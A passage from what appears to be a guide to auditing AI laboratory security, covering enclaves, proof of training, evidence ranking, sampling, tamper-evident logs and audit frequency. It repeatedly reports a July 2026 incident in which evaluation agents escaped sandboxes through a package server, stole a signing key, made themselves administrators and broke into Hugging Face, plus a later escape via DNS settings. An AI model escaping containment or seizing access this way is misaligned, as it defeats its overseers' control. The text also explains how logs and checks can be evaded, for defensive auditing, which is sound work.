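Encryption on disk does not protect weights from an administrator who can read a running server's memory. Confidential computing aims to protect them with an enclave, a protected area whose contents the chip encrypts in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip creates a new encryption key whenever an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud provider that inspected the memory would see only encrypted data.

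In hardware attestation, the chip computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of the approved software. The auditor also sends a random number that the chip has to include in its answer, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

A laboratory could release the key to its weights only to machines with a correct attestation. To test this, the auditor could change one byte of the approved software, or submit an old attestation, and ask for the key. Both requests should fail.

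A correct hash identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program allows remote logins, an administrator can log in and copy the weights. Someone therefore has to read the source code, rebuild the program from it and confirm that the hashes match. The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer, which controls the keys and some firmware that outsiders cannot inspect.

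Parts of this technology are already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected machine and publishes which versions of the model and software it approves. The paper also mentions that Anthropic has published its own technical approach. Neither is evidence that a laboratory has protected a frontier training cluster this way.

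### The OpenMined trials

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the partners wanted to find out whether two organizations could run an evaluation together without revealing the model or the test data to each other. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret test questions. Both organizations approved the code before it ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

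The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so everyone spent most of the time reaching agreement. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but the evaluators could see the model's architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also reports that the model and data were public.

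In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that involved real secrets. AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google was not supposed to be able to see the questions.

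The second guarantee was weaker than it sounds. Trask and colleagues report that outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code or independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust it not to access their questions. AVERI knew it could not inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement, which may be reasonable for a first trial. A security auditor who suspects the laboratory should insist on a different cloud provider or verify the attestation independently.

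Both trials ran on a single H100. The next step for the 2026 trial is to connect many such machines, which a frontier model would require. An enclave would still protect only the copy of the model inside it and provide no information about copies elsewhere.

### Proof of training

An auditor can use proof of training to check that the declared data and code produced a model. During training, the laboratory regularly saves the weights and records the data, settings and random seeds it used since the last save. The auditor chooses some of the intervals between saves, repeats the training for them on a trusted cluster and compares the results. If they match, the auditor has good evidence that the laboratory used compute for the declared run.

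Repeating every interval would be too expensive, but a small sample can miss falsified intervals when there are few of them. If the laboratory falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated 50 at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

Chips also introduce slight random differences, so repeating an honestly reported computation may not give exactly the same result. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They worry more about malicious code that loads precomputed results to make a false run look genuine. To rule that out, someone has to examine the code, which is among a laboratory's most closely guarded secrets.

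*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that data centers could begin keeping the necessary records within a year, but that a secure system for repeating the work would take at least two years to develop. An internal audit team could start sooner by repeating a few intervals of the work on the laboratory's own cluster. This would keep the code in-house, but the team would have to trust the machines it was auditing.

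A valid proof for one run does not rule out other runs, so the auditor still needs compute accounting. Two research proposals would make the accounting more reliable:

- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a special processor that issues signed receipts for a chip's work and can confirm when the chip was idle.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The laboratory would later have to show that its declared work matches those hashes.

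Auditors can rely on the receipts only if they trust the new hardware, and on the traffic records only if they are confident that no cable bypasses the recorder. Baker and colleagues think a determined operator could probably get around both kinds of hardware check until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, laboratories can improve their scheduler records and install rack-level power meters, neither of which needs new chips.

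### Computing and knowledge outside the count

Compute accounting covers only the chips the auditor knows about. A team could rent chips through a subsidiary, borrow a partner's cluster or use free cloud credits, and the laboratory's records would still balance. The invoices and vendor payments used to check the asset list may reveal some of these providers, but the auditor should also search cloud credit agreements and expense claims. Splitting a training run among several providers makes it harder to recognize, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

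Staff may know about computing that the records omit. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, and they list finance, procurement and data-center staff among those who might notice hidden computing. Auditors could learn more from a private interview with the person who pays the cloud bills than from another month of power readings.

Egress limits also do little to protect algorithmic insights, which need their own security level. RAND observes that even a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head.

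A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its responses, which is called distillation. A billion tokens of responses take up about four gigabytes, 500 times less than the full weights in the example, and can be downloaded in under an hour at 10 megabits a second. The rival may be a paying customer, and a limit on each account does little against someone who can open hundreds. To test the laboratory's defenses, the auditor can collect responses in bulk through several accounts with different names and payment details, and see whether the laboratory connects them.

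## What evidence an audit should produce

After testing the sandboxes, monitoring, accounts and weight storage, an auditor has to convince people, such as board members, who didn't see the nightly tests and can't repeat them. Their confidence in the audit should depend on what evidence the auditor kept, who selected it and how easily someone could have faked it.

### Ranking evidence by how hard it is to fake

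Financial auditors already have rules for judging evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. Under the PCAOB's earlier *Auditing Standard No. 15*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is also more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

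For the claim "no sandbox can reach the internet", these rules suggest roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the auditor gets | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by staff | An engineer's word that the sandboxes are closed | The engineer may know the design but not the exceptions |
| Document | The network policy and diagram | Nobody may have built what the diagram shows |
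| Screenshot | A picture of the firewall settings | It shows one sandbox at a moment the laboratory chose |
| Configuration export | A file of the rules for all 800 sandboxes | Someone can edit the file, and it may leave out shared servers |
| Logs taken at source | A year of traffic records, copied from the network equipment by the auditor | Nothing got out, but perhaps nothing tried |
| Test the auditor repeats | The laboratory's own probe, run again in sandboxes the auditor picks | The probe may try only routes the laboratory already knows about |
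| Test the auditor designs | A new probe that tries every shared service | It covers only the test dates and the routes the auditor thought of |

At OpenAI before the July attack, the first four kinds of evidence could all have supported the claim, because the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Traffic logs from the package server could have disproved the claim. A repeated test would have helped only if OpenAI's own probe included an attempt to leave the sandbox through that server.

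The order isn't strict. A test the auditor designs may cover one night, while the traffic logs cover the whole year. The auditor needs the logs to show that nothing got out and the test to show that the block would have stopped an attempt. Even a statement can be strong evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. If an engineer admits that the team opens the route most Fridays, the auditor has little reason to doubt it.

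FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, makes a similar distinction. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a provider to show that its firewall rules are in place and, separately, that they block traffic. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and can't review only documents or screenshots. A May preview of the rules (FedRAMP, 2026) was stricter, barring assessors from relying on screenshots or configuration dumps except to evaluate the process that produces them. FedRAMP wrote these rules for cloud services, but a laboratory and its auditor could put the same requirements in their contract.

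Weaker evidence can still support a narrower conclusion. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether further training could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous. METR worked from documentation, without access to the model's weights, so it could judge the method but not confirm the results. But if an audit claims AAL-2 and relies on interviews and policies, readers should treat it as AAL-1.

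### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 credentials, and an auditor tests 25 at random, a common sample size for testing controls, and finds them all sound. If a fraction *p* of all the credentials were faulty, the chance that *n* random ones would all pass would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large samples.

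| Sample size, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Credentials that could still be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 5,650 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The bound means that the sample is too small to rule out 5,650 faulty credentials, not that this many are probably faulty. In a sample of 60, one failure raises the bound to 7.7%, or about 3,800 credentials. If the auditor replaces the failed credential with another and reports a clean sample, the result is meaningless.

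Samples are poor at finding rare faults. If 10 of the 50,000 credentials are faulty, a random sample of 60 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor would have to test about 13,000 to have a 95% chance. The attacker at Grafana Labs needed only one missed credential. Sampling therefore works well for judging how consistently staff follow a procedure, but badly for showing that something never happens, such as that no sandbox can reach the internet.

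The auditor should also test the most dangerous items separately. If 200 of the credentials can read model weights, a random sample of 60 has a 79% chance of including none of them, so the auditor should test all 200. The bound applies only to the list the auditor sampled from. If researchers have pasted another 2,000 keys into notebooks, the sample provides no information about those.

### Checking every record automatically

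A program could check all 50,000 credentials every night. This removes sampling error, so the program can find faults even if only ten credentials have them. FedRAMP's earlier *Persistent Validation and Assessment* rules required providers to validate machine-based systems at least once every three days.

An automated check may test the wrong thing. For example, it might read each credential's expiry date but never try an expired credential, and so miss a system that still accepts it. It might also crash partway through the records and report no failures. FedRAMP warns in its guidance for assessors that "automation is not proof by itself" and that a green status can hide missing accounts or an incomplete inventory.

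The auditor should follow the check from beginning to end, as FedRAMP recommends, to find out which systems it covers, where the data comes from, what code or human decision produces the result, what counts as a failure and what happens after one. For the credential check, the auditor would compare the number of credentials with the number of results, read the code and add a credential that should fail. The auditor could then test a random sample of 60 credentials by hand to estimate how often the program makes mistakes. If the program gave the right answer for all 60, its error rate is probably below 5%.

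Failures in the results may be a sign that a check is working. FedRAMP distinguishes a sound check that has found a real weakness from a check that gives unreliable results. A check that reports a dozen faults, each of which an engineer can confirm, is more believable than an untested one that has reported none all year.

An audit should never count a missing result as a pass. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built software that accepts evidence only if its scope, configuration, source, age and integrity match the claim. If required evidence is missing, the result is "inconclusive". They tested the software on an AI tool that looks for bugs in code. When they changed the tool's model, the software stopped accepting evidence from the old model.

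Lupo and colleagues found that updating a conclusion took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one setting and 1.62 seconds for 1,000. They timed only calculations on stored evidence on a single machine. They did not measure how long the evidence took to collect or whether the tool found the right bugs. Still, with calculations this fast, a laboratory has little excuse for displaying an old passing result after the system has changed.

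### A four-entry tamper-evident log

The traffic logs and access records are only useful if nobody has rewritten them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: sandbox 17 starts with its internet route closed | None | a3f1 |
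| 2 | 09:40: engineer K opens the route | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 10:25: engineer K closes the route | 7c20 | e94b |
| 4 | 11:00: sandbox 17 stops | e94b | 15d8 |

The system calculates each new hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. Suppose K later changes entry 2 to "engineer K inspects the route". The hash of entry 2 changes, perhaps to 5b6e, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7c20. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch between these two entries.

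K can repair the break by recalculating entries 3 and 4 as well. The chain is then consistent, but it ends in a different value, say 91c7. Only someone who kept the original value, 15d8, can tell that K rewrote the log. If that value is stored on a server K administers, K can change it too. The laboratory should therefore send the latest hash to someone outside the laboratory, such as the auditor. The hash is short, so it is easy to send, and it reveals very little because it doesn't contain the text of the log.

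The laboratory also has to send the hash often. If K opens the route at 09:40 and the laboratory sends the next hash at 10:00, K has 20 minutes to rewrite entry 2 before an outsider holds a hash that depends on it. Sending a hash every minute would cut this to less than a minute.

A dishonest laboratory could also keep two hash chains and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each chain would pass every check on its own, but the auditor and the regulator can discover the duplication by comparing the latest hashes they received.

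### Events that never reach the log

If K switches off logging at 09:39 and back on at 10:26, the log never records that the route was open. Every hash will still match, including the ones held outside, because the chain can show that nobody changed the entries but not that they are complete. Someone also has to decide what to log. In a study of 85 machine-learning projects, Foalem and colleagues found that developers generally did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability, so an auditor of those subjects would have had little logged evidence to examine.

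The best remedy is a second record that K doesn't control. The network equipment might show that sandbox 17 sent three gigabytes to the internet between 09:40 and 10:25, a transfer with no matching entry in the log. The laboratory can also have each sandbox write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that K's 47 minutes without logging would appear as a gap.

An outside record loses some of its value as evidence if it passes through the laboratory. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Policy Statement on Evaluating Reliability of External Electronic Information* describes a rule for financial auditors who receive outside information from the company they are auditing. They must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. For a cloud bill, the simplest test is to get a copy directly from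 the cloud provider.

### The cost of records that survive a crash

A log can also lose entries by accident. A computer usually holds new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a crash can erase the most recent records. An auditor may need those records, because an attack can cause the crash, as when agents brought down OpenAI's package server on July 4.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much it costs to prevent this. His prototype records each decision to allow or refuse a request to an AI system. It returns a signed receipt that specifies whether the record is safely on disk. On a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, with four workers running in parallel, he found:

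| Method | Records per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the record in memory and write it later | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Wait until the record is on disk | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The prototype combined 100,000 records into a signed batch in 97 milliseconds, and an auditor could then confirm that a particular record belonged to the batch in a few millionths of a second.

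If agents took 10,000 actions a second, a laboratory would need about 41 such logs to record every action on disk before it ran. It would be more practical to wait for the disk write only before rare and dangerous actions, such as copying weights, changing permissions or opening a network route. For all other actions, the laboratory should know how many seconds of records a crash could erase.

These results come from one researcher testing one simple rule on one machine, and a data center's storage could perform very differently. The prototype also can't detect an action that bypasses it, or stop someone who has stolen the signing key from creating a false history. Beshane acknowledges these limits and reports that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce its claimed performance.

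### Evidence from each phase of development

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need for reasonable assurance at each phase of a model's life. The version below shortens their list and adds sandbox and network records, because their evaluation phase covers only tests of the model.

| Phase | Evidence | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Complete board and risk committee minutes | Look for work that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
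| Data | Records of where training data came from and what the filters removed | Trace a worrying output back to its source and check why the filter missed it |
| Training | Saved weights and the history of code and settings | Look for changes that nobody authorized or documented |
| Evaluation | Complete red-team reports, sandbox settings and traffic logs | Check whether repairs fixed the cause or only blocked one prompt |
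| Release | Hashes of the tested model and the released one | Confirm that they match |
| Use | Security logs and incident reports | Study attacks that the laboratory blocked, to see how close they came |

In the governance phase, the auditor also tests whether a safety framework has any effect by asking for a documented case in which it stopped or significantly changed a project. If there isn't one, the framework may never have been needed, or staff may be ignoring it. The auditor would have to examine some borderline decisions to find out which.

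Much of this evidence disappears quickly. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes incident data on its normal schedule before anyone investigates. Similarly, if a laboratory keeps sandbox logs for 30 days and the auditor arrives at the end of the year, 11 months of logs are gone. The laboratory and the auditor should agree on how long to keep each record before the audit period begins.

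### The findings register and the evidence index

The findings register lists every failure, including those the laboratory disputes. An entry for sandbox 17 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An engineer opened sandbox 17 to the internet for 45 minutes without approval |
| Criterion | No sandbox can open a connection to the internet |
| Evidence | E-14 (traffic record) and E-15 (list of approved exceptions) |
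| Rating and reason | High: an agent was running, and three gigabytes left the sandbox |
| Recommendation | Require a second person to approve any change to the route |
| Laboratory's response | Accepts the finding but disputes the rating |
| Owner and due date | Head of infrastructure, April 30 |

The evidence index identifies each item, such as E-14, and records who obtained it, from which system, when and with what query, along with a hash of the file. Another auditor can then repeat the query or confirm that the file hasn't changed. The files can stay in the laboratory's clean room.

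For samples, the index should also show how the auditor selected the items. The auditor first saves the complete list and its hash, then draws the random numbers. If both sides can verify this order, the laboratory can't remove awkward items after learning which ones were selected, and the auditor can't keep drawing until the sample looks good. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

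A good way to test the index is to ask an auditor who did not work on the original audit to use it to reproduce five conclusions. If they can't, or if they reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the board should know before it relies on the other conclusions.

### The full report and the public version

The full report is for the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, any reservations and the recommended repairs. They also suggest that the lead auditor sign it, because requiring a signature has improved results in financial auditing. The report should also include the laboratory's objections. FedRAMP requires the assessor's summary to include areas of dispute as well as failures, and lets providers change how an assessment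 looks but not what it means.

The audit report must also address evidence the auditor requested but didn't receive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. If a laboratory withholds its traffic logs in this way, the auditor could fairly conclude that it chose to leave its claim that the sandbox is isolated unproven, but shouldn't assume that the sandbox is open.

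The public version can be short. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary and that the auditor attest that it is fair. For the sandboxes, it might read:

> We tested all 800 sandboxes that the laboratory operates, on 90 randomly chosen nights between January and June. We did not test three outside providers. One sandbox was open to the internet for 45 minutes. The laboratory refused our request for staff messages about network exceptions. Our assurance level is AAL-2. We removed two passages that describe unrepaired weaknesses.

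A reader of this summary can see what the auditor tested, what went wrong and what is missing, but nothing in it would help an attacker much. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, the summary should mention the dispute.

### Wording that should make a reader suspicious

| Wording | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of unauthorized access." | Did the auditor have the logs that would have shown it? |
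| "The controls are suitably designed." | Did anyone test whether they worked, and for how long? |
| "We reviewed a sample of systems." | How many, out of how many, and who chose them? |
| "All checks passed." | How many systems sent no result? |
| "The audit covered our key systems." | Who decided which systems were key, and where are the riskiest models? |
| "The auditor received appropriate access." | What did the auditor request and not receive? |
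| "We have resolved all serious findings." | Who rated them, and who tested the repairs? |

Honest auditors use some of these phrases too. Brundage and colleagues use the words "no evidence" in an example of an AAL-1 conclusion, but they also specify that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used API access. Those details let a reader judge how thoroughly the auditor could investigate.

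## How often to look, and what periodic review misses

A public summary that was accurate when an auditor signed it can be wrong a week later if an engineer has since opened a network route or rebuilt a server. How soon auditors find the resulting fault depends on how often they look and how likely their tests are to catch it.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a fault appears at a random moment between two audits and lasts until an auditor finds it. The audits are a time *T* apart, and each has a probability *d* of catching the fault. On average, the fault is half an interval old when the next audit takes place. Auditors need 1/*d* audits on average to catch it, so after that next audit they need 1/*d* − 1 more. The mean delay is therefore:

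*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Other faults disappear before the next audit. An engineer might open a route on Monday and close it on Friday. If audits are a time *T* apart and a fault lasts for a shorter time *L*, the probability that an audit falls while the fault is present is *L*/*T*. For a five-day fault and annual audits, that is 1.4%.

With *d* = 0.7, different intervals give these results:

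| Time between checks | Mean delay in finding a lasting fault | Chance that a check falls within a five-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11 months | 1.4% |
| Three months | 2.8 months | 5.5% |
| One week | 6.5 days | 71% |
| Three days | 2.8 days | 100% |
| One day | 22 hours | 100% |

A frequent check can be useful even if it usually misses the fault. A daily check with a 10% chance of catching a fault on each run finds it after nine and a half days on average, whereas a perfect annual audit takes an average of six months.

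However, the formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of success, as it does when auditors test a random 70% of the sandboxes each night. If their probe can detect only 70% of the ways out of a sandbox, it will never find the other 30%, however often it runs. More frequent checks help find problems in sandboxes that earlier checks skipped, but finding ways out that the probe can't detect requires a better probe.

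Auditors who read a year of logs can also find a route that closed months ago and learn what happened, but too late to stop it.

### Applying this to July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives enough dates to calculate how likely an annual test, held on a random day, was to fall within two periods. Agents first used the package server to reach an outside address on May 26, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on July 6, about 40 days later. The test had an 11% chance of falling in that period. After the rebuild, agents had internet access from July 8 until responders began stopping the evaluation on July 19. The chance for those 12 days was about 3%.

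Frequent checks would have done much better. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and got a Hugging Face server to reveal its credentials just over three days later, on July 11. If a program had compared the package server's outgoing traffic with a list of approved software sources, with a 70% chance of detecting the agents each time, a daily schedule would have run it at least three times before the break-in and given at least a 97% chance of catching them. The chance would have been 32% with a weekly check and less than 1% with an annual one.

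Even a daily check could have missed the gap in the boundary if it sent the wrong requests. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. A probe that sent the same requests that day would have shown the boundary as closed, about 35 hours before agents found another way through it.

An investigation that covers a fixed period can also miss things. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to 7 of the 56 days from May 26 to July 20. The investigators could explain the attack in detail, but not why nobody had prevented it.

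A periodic audit might still have found the weak boundary before any agent used it. A test that gave the auditor control of the package server could have revealed it on any day. If the server had been set up that way for a year before May 26, an annual audit with *d* = 0.7 would have had a 70% chance of finding the weakness first. For a long-standing design flaw, running the right test matters more than auditing often.

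This reply works for the original server but not for the rebuilt one. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild, and an annual audit had about a 0.5% chance of falling within that period. To find the new weakness in time, someone had to test the server in response to OpenAI's rebuild.

### Scheduled, triggered and automated review

Brundage and colleagues argue that things that change faster should be audited more often. They propose deep reviews once or twice a year for governance, safety culture and incident response, reviews triggered by events such as training runs and releases, and continuous automated checks for configurations and other things that change quickly. They add that the timing should also depend on how dangerous a failure would be. For example, a control on weight storage may rarely change, but leaving it broken for months would be too dangerous.

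According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Full quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one takes weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up. In an AI laboratory, much of this work would fall on the engineers who repair the controls. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident.

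An audit plan can become outdated. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks it is based on at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends doing so every quarter. Gomez and colleagues give an example of why a year may be too long. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed operations. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have underestimated how much an attacker could automate.

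Each control should have one main rhythm, so that everyone can tell when a check is overdue. No standard sets the intervals for an AI development environment, but these would be a reasonable start:

| Control | Main rhythm | When |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked routes out of sandboxes | Automated | Every night |
| Separation between tasks | Automated | Every night |
| Logs from every workload | Automated | Every hour |
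| Accounts, permissions and leavers' credentials | Automated | Every day |
| Data leaving weight storage | Automated | Every day |
| Compute accounting | Automated | Every day, with a monthly total |
| Resistance to attack by capable agents | Triggered | Before a large training run or a restart |
| Sandboxes at outside test providers | Triggered | Before the provider receives a model |
| Approval to remove safeguards | Triggered | Before each run without them |
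| Response to alerts and emergency shutdown | Scheduled | Every quarter, without notice |
| Staff screening and building security | Scheduled | Every year |
| Decisions by managers and the board | Scheduled | Every year |

The other review schedules can support the main one. For example, an auditor might repeat some of the nightly sandbox tests by hand during the annual review to check whether the program still works.

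### Events that should trigger a review

Gomez and colleagues suggest safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability and missing safety approvals as reasons for an unscheduled review. For a development environment, the list should include at least five events:

| Event | Why an earlier conclusion may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new or rebuilt cluster | It has its own routes, accounts and default settings | All the basic probes, and whether every machine sends logs |
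| A new test provider | The model will run on machines that the auditor hasn't tested | The same probes, run at the provider |
| Safeguards switched off | The sandbox may have to contain actions that a filter used to block | An escape test with the same safeguards off |
| A more capable model | It may be able to exploit a weakness that earlier models could not | An attack on a copy of the environment, using the new model |
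| An incident, including one at another laboratory | Something that people relied on has failed | Whether the same weakness exists elsewhere |

A laboratory usually finds out how capable a model is by testing it, but by then the model is already in a sandbox. The review for a more capable model should therefore be triggered by something the laboratory knows beforehand, such as the amount of computing it plans to use for training. The laboratory could also review the sandbox before the first test of every new model.

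Triggered reviews have to be fast. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations the day after it brought the rebuilt server online. Few research teams would wait two months for every new cluster. Dividing the review in two is better. The basic probes take hours and must pass before any work starts. The auditor then completes the slower tests over the following weeks, while the new cluster runs only lower-risk work.

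Engineers in a hurry may forget to report an event that should trigger a review, or decide that it doesn't count. The auditor should compile its own list of these events from cloud contracts, scheduler records and the history of safeguard settings, and compare it with the reviews the laboratory carried out. If the list has 12 events for a quarter and the laboratory reviewed nine, the three missing reviews are a finding, even if nothing went wrong.

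Too many triggers would also be a problem, because unplanned reviews take people away from other audits and put demands on teams that may already be dealing with an incident. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. If a change affects only one probe, the laboratory can rerun that probe and carry on.

### Conclusions that expire

Small changes can quickly make an audit's conclusion unreliable. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day to a cluster, and each has a 0.1% chance of opening a route to the internet. After 30 days, or 600 changes, the chance that at least one has opened a route is 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). After a year, it is almost certain that one has. Even if an audit correctly found no such route in January, its conclusion would be unreliable by December.

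Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lose its status automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a sandbox, it might read:

> No sandbox in cluster A can open a connection to the internet. This conclusion is valid until September 30 for the models listed below, provided the network rules and the package server remain as we tested them.

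If an engineer then changes the package server, the laboratory marks the conclusion "under review". If the probes pass, the conclusion becomes valid again, and if they fail, the laboratory withdraws it. The conclusion expires after September 30 even if nobody has recorded a change, because some changes never reach the records.

The laboratory must also decide what to do with work that depends on a conclusion under review. In the prototype by Lupo and colleagues, a software change waits for an up-to-date verdict on the tool that checks the code. If the wait exceeds a set limit, the verdict is "inconclusive", and a written policy determines whether to block the change or let it through as a recorded exception. A laboratory could use the same rule for training runs, with blocking as the default for dangerous-capability tests.

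Lupo and colleagues also distinguish changes in the evidence from changes in the policy. If a laboratory decides to tolerate less risk, the old test results are still accurate but may no longer be good enough. For example, a sandbox that resisted 300 escape attempts would not meet a new rule that requires 3,000, even though the sandbox itself has not changed.

A material change is one that makes an earlier conclusion unreliable until someone checks it again. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which changes should count. Financial auditors can measure an error in money and compare it with the company's profit, but security has no such unit. In September 2026, a mistake in the domain-name settings was enough to let a model escape at OpenAI, while a laboratory could replace thousands of chips without affecting its security. It is just as hard to say how much more capable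 a model has to be before it needs a new review.

The laboratory and the auditor also have different incentives when deciding what counts as a material change. A high threshold saves the laboratory time, while a low one makes the auditor less likely to be blamed for missing a change. Until there is an agreed standard, it seems best to treat a change as material if it affects any of the conditions stated in an audit conclusion, however small the change looks. The two sides can then argue about the list of conditions before the audit, when the argument isn't delaying a training run.

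### Lessons from government systems and Microsoft

Government agencies had to decide how often to check their security controls long before AI laboratories did. In NIST's 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, not necessarily every second. An agency sets the frequency for each control based on how quickly the control changes, how much damage its failure would do, whether it has known weaknesses and what threats the agency faces.

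This method suits an AI laboratory well because the laboratory can use it to check sandbox routes every night and building security once a year for the same stated reasons. But the guide doesn't supply the intervals, and it wasn't written for systems containing software agents that search for a way out. A laboratory that follows it should expect to choose much shorter intervals for sandboxes than an agency would for an ordinary office system.

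FedRAMP's newer program for cloud services, called 20x, sets intervals for checks. Its pilot rules had a three-day limit for automated checks and a looser one of seven days. At least every three months, providers also had to check everything that a machine can't test. FedRAMP required them to treat a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability, so they had to fix a crashed check as they would any other vulnerability.

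Evidence about how well this works is still limited. The pilot's second phase ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services, reports in *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026) that FedRAMP finalized new rules in June and that they become mandatory on January 1, 2027. Providers may therefore have to follow different intervals from those in the pilot.

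A laboratory can copy the division between automated and manual checks, but three days between checks is probably too long for a sandbox that holds a capable model. In the July example, a check every three days would have had about a 71% chance of catching the agents before the break-in, and a daily check at least 97%. FedRAMP's rules apply to cloud services that agencies use, which tend to change less than a research cluster.

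The 2023 breach of Microsoft email accounts shows what certificates and periodic audits can miss. Hackers linked to China broke into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts, investigated the breach and published its report in 2024. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that give access to an account. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

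Microsoft's cloud services held SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and government authorizations at the time. The key was overdue for retirement for about two years, long enough for more than one annual audit. Auditors who check samples can easily miss one old key, but a simple program that listed every overdue key could have found it the day after it was due for retirement.

The case applies quite directly to AI laboratories, which also depend on signing keys. OpenAI's agents stole one from the package server in July and used it to make themselves administrators. But the Board's most serious criticism was of Microsoft's security culture, which it called inadequate. It concluded this by interviewing people and examining decisions, including the decision to stop replacing keys. Daily automated reports of the old key would have helped only if someone at Microsoft had taken them seriously.

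### What continuous auditing misses

OpenAI accepts that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", so it wants its own models to attack its environments continuously. Even when such testing works, it has several limits.

Automated checking can only test what engineers have connected to it. People tend to automate what is easy to measure, which can leave large gaps. In the machine-learning projects that Foalem and colleagues studied, 89.3% of the calls to responsible-AI software concerned privacy and only 2.1% concerned fairness. A laboratory could similarly have hundreds of checks on its firewalls and none on the chat channel where engineers agree to exceptions. The annual review should therefore include a search for systems and risks that no automated check covers.

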